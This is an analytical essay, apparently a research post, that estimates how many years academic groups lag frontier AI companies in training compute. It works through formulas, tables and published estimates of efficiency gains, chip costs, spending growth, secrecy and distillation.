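Whether academics catch up depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls with training compute C as C^−0.05, the slope in the 2020 scaling laws. If a company's model is 0.50 above the floor, an academic group with a ten-thousandth of the compute is 0.79 above it, a gap of 0.29. If efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year for five years and both budgets stay fixed, the gap shrinks to 0.20. But if the company also raises its spending 3.5-fold a year while the group's budget stays fixed, the gap remains about 0.30.

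On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, models do not converge even with constant budgets. Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln C, so a 10,000-fold compute gap always corresponds to a capability gap of 0.168 × ln 10,000, or about 1.5. This is 1.5 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Meek models therefore do converge with frontier models on prediction error and on any test with a maximum score, but not necessarily on harder tasks that only the best models can do.

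Companies could also temporarily limit their own models. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Academics could catch up on loss while companies waited, but a limit on loss alone would still let companies improve their models through reinforcement learning.

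### How long a group has to wait

Let R be the cost of a frontier run divided by an academic group's budget. Each year, better algorithms and data cut the FLOP needed by a factor e, a dollar buys h times as many FLOP, and the group's budget grows by a factor b. After t years, the group can afford the run when

(e × h × b)^t = R

Taking logarithms gives the lag:

t = ln R ÷ ln(e × h × b)

Three values of e cover most of the evidence. Small GPT-2-scale runs suggest about 1.6, the eight-month halving time for language models gives a value close to 3, and Anson Ho's estimate that includes post-training is 10. For chips, h = 1.4 roughly matches the long-run growth in NVIDIA's speed per dollar, and a fixed budget means b = 1. With R = 10,000 and e = 3, the lag is 9.21 ÷ ln 4.2, or 6.4 years.

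The table applies the formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and to the three academic settings introduced at the start, assuming each uses its hardware for a month. R is rounded.

| Setting | R | Lag in years, e = 1.6 | e = 3 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single group, 8 chips | 10,000 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| University cluster, 500 chips | 200 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Public supercomputer, 5,000 chips | 20 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

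The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so an error in the size of the frontier run changes it relatively little. At e = 3, doubling R adds about six months to the lag, and a tenfold larger academic budget shortens it by 1.6 years. The uncertainty in e has a larger effect, changing the single group's lag by almost eight years.

Two other calculations of the total fall in cost give lags within this range. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which gives a lag of 6.7 years for R = 10,000. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a lag of ten years for the same R.

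The value of h is too optimistic for some groups. The cost of renting a fixed amount of H100 computation fell by only about a fifth between early 2023 and March 2026, so h was roughly 1.08 for a group that rented those chips throughout. With that value, the lag is 7.8 years at e = 3 and almost 17 years at e = 1.6.

### When frontier spending keeps growing

Companies have increased their spending. If it grows by a factor of s each year, the frontier's effective compute, which counts algorithmic gains as well as extra FLOP, grows by a factor of e × h × s a year, while the group's grows by e × h × b.

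With e = 3, h = 1.4, b = 1 and s = 2.5, the frontier's effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and the group's 4.2-fold. In a year, the group therefore makes as much progress as the frontier made in ln 4.2 ÷ ln 10.5 years, or 0.61. The other 0.39 of a year adds to the lag. In general,

yearly growth of the lag = 1 − ln(e × h × b) ÷ ln(e × h × s)

If these rates had also held in the past, a group with R = 10,000 could now match a frontier model from 3.9 years ago (ln 10,000 ÷ ln 10.5). It will take the group 6.4 years to match today's frontier model. Its lag therefore grows by 0.39 years each year, from 3.9 years now to 6.4 years when it matches today's model.

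| Yearly growth of frontier spending | Yearly growth of the lag in years, e = 1.6 | e = 3 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Faster progress in algorithms makes the lag grow more slowly, but it cannot shrink the lag if everyone shares the gains equally. Shrinking it would then require academic budgets to grow faster than frontier spending (b > s). If frontier spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a group with $16,000 today would need $8.4 million in five years to keep its lag constant.

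The two growth rates may also be linked. When training becomes cheaper, companies might save the money or train larger models. Epoch AI argues that the outcome depends partly on whether AI replaces other goods and services or complements them. If it mostly replaces them, cheaper training increases AI's share of the economy's spending. An increase in e could then raise s, so the same efficiency gain that makes old models affordable for academics would also widen the compute gap.

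### Has frontier growth slowed?

The newest published trend is steeper than the 2.5-fold growth in the example. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reported that frontier training costs had grown 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold a year since 2020. The two figures are consistent, because if chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year, a 3.5-fold rise in spending would buy 5.2 times as much compute. At s = 3.5 and e = 3, the lag grows by almost half a year every year.

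Earlier estimates of cost growth were lower. Cottier and colleagues found 2.4-fold growth a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models. The higher 2026 figure doesn't prove that spending has accelerated, since the estimates cover different periods and may cover different models.

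An average since 2020 also cannot show whether growth slowed recently. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little data exists on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

The available data suggest that the largest single runs have been growing more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive run to date, and finds that it rose about tenfold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026, or about twofold a year. However, the database may be missing expensive runs that companies have not described.

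The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would reach around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fiftieth of that, or 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, though its largest may have used more. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the large model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be three times Grok 4's total a year and a half later, or about twofold growth a year. However, Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its time, so starting from it could exaggerate the slowdown.

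Companies' total spending on compute shows no such slowdown. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. These totals include experiments and answering users' requests, so they can keep rising even if the final training runs grow more slowly. The growth of the largest runs has probably slowed since mid-2025, but there is too little evidence to replace 3.5 with a reliable new figure. Even with twofold annual growth, the lag would increase by four months each year at e = 3.

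Physical limits could slow growth further. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach nine months by around 2027 and argues that longer ones would not be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year and cost growth from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. Companies could make up for this by using more chips at once.

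The supply of chips is another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, and within five years they use about 80% of it. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry's output. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But at 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $190 million to $100 billion in five years, so the trend cannot continue for long without enormous growth in AI revenue.

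If frontier spending stopped growing, the lag would stop increasing but would not shrink. A single group at e = 3 would settle at a lag of 6.4 years.

### If small budgets gain less

So far, e has been the same for everyone. Some methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs, so the frontier's rate may be higher than a university's. Call the two rates e_F and e_A. The group's wait for today's model depends on its own rate:

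t = ln R ÷ ln(e_A × h × b)

The yearly growth of the lag depends on both:

1 − ln(e_A × h × b) ÷ ln(e_F × h × s)

With e_A = 1.6, e_F = 3, h = 1.4, b = 1 and s = 3.5, the wait for today's model is 11.4 years, and the lag grows by 0.70 years a year. Matching the growth in frontier spending would no longer keep the lag constant. The group's budget would have to grow 6.6-fold a year (3.5 × 3 ÷ 1.6) to also make up for its slower algorithmic progress.

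Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Adopting it would widen the gap in effective compute 3.6-fold, even if both developers used it perfectly and neither spent more. At e = 3, that adds almost 11 months to the lag.

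The assumed rate of 1.6 for academics may be too low. It comes mostly from pretraining small models, so it leaves out gains from post-training. Better data filtering also seems to help small runs more than large ones. The frontier's rate could be too high, because outside estimates spanning a decade may count some of the benefit of extra compute as progress in algorithms. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep this error small in their own figures.

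Treating e_A as constant is also a simplification. A group that moves from its own eight chips to a public supercomputer can use methods that were not worth using before, so the extra compute shortens its lag by more than the basic formula predicts.

### What the formula leaves out

R compares single training runs, but a frontier company also pays for the experiments that precede them. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, enough to rent H100s for more than 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A university has to repeat these experiments only if the company keeps the results secret.

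Experiments also affect how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a company with ten times the research compute and equally productive staff improves its software 2.8 times as fast. Pilz and colleagues add that rich companies can also attract more of the best researchers. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but they show how e_F could exceed e_A even for methods that work equally well at every scale.

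Secrecy can be added to the formula. If academics learn of each new method d years after companies start using it, they begin with algorithms that are less efficient by a factor of e^d. The lag becomes

t = (ln R + d × ln e) ÷ ln(e × h × b)

At e = 3, h = 1.4 and b = 1, a one-year delay adds nine months to the lag. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost outside customers, so h may differ between developers too.

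A group that can afford to train a model may still be unable to run it as intensively as a company does. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute. The same model can therefore achieve different results depending on how much compute its users can afford for each task.

The formula also assumes that each group has only the models it trains itself. When companies release their weights, 6.4 years is a poor estimate of how long academics must wait to study a capability. Heim and Pilz note that a developer cannot take back released weights, so this access is more secure than API access.

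Distillation can also shorten the wait for a trained model. For companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute and budgets that grow as fast as the frontier's, the formula gives a steady lag of ln 10 ÷ ln(e × h × s). At s = 3.5, this is about ten months for e = 3 and seven months for e = 10. The best open models are only three or four months behind on general indexes, though DeepSeek was eight months behind in CAISI's tests. The formula therefore seems to overestimate the lag of developers who can learn from a stronger model's outputs, and it may also overestimate the lag of universities that train on such outputs.
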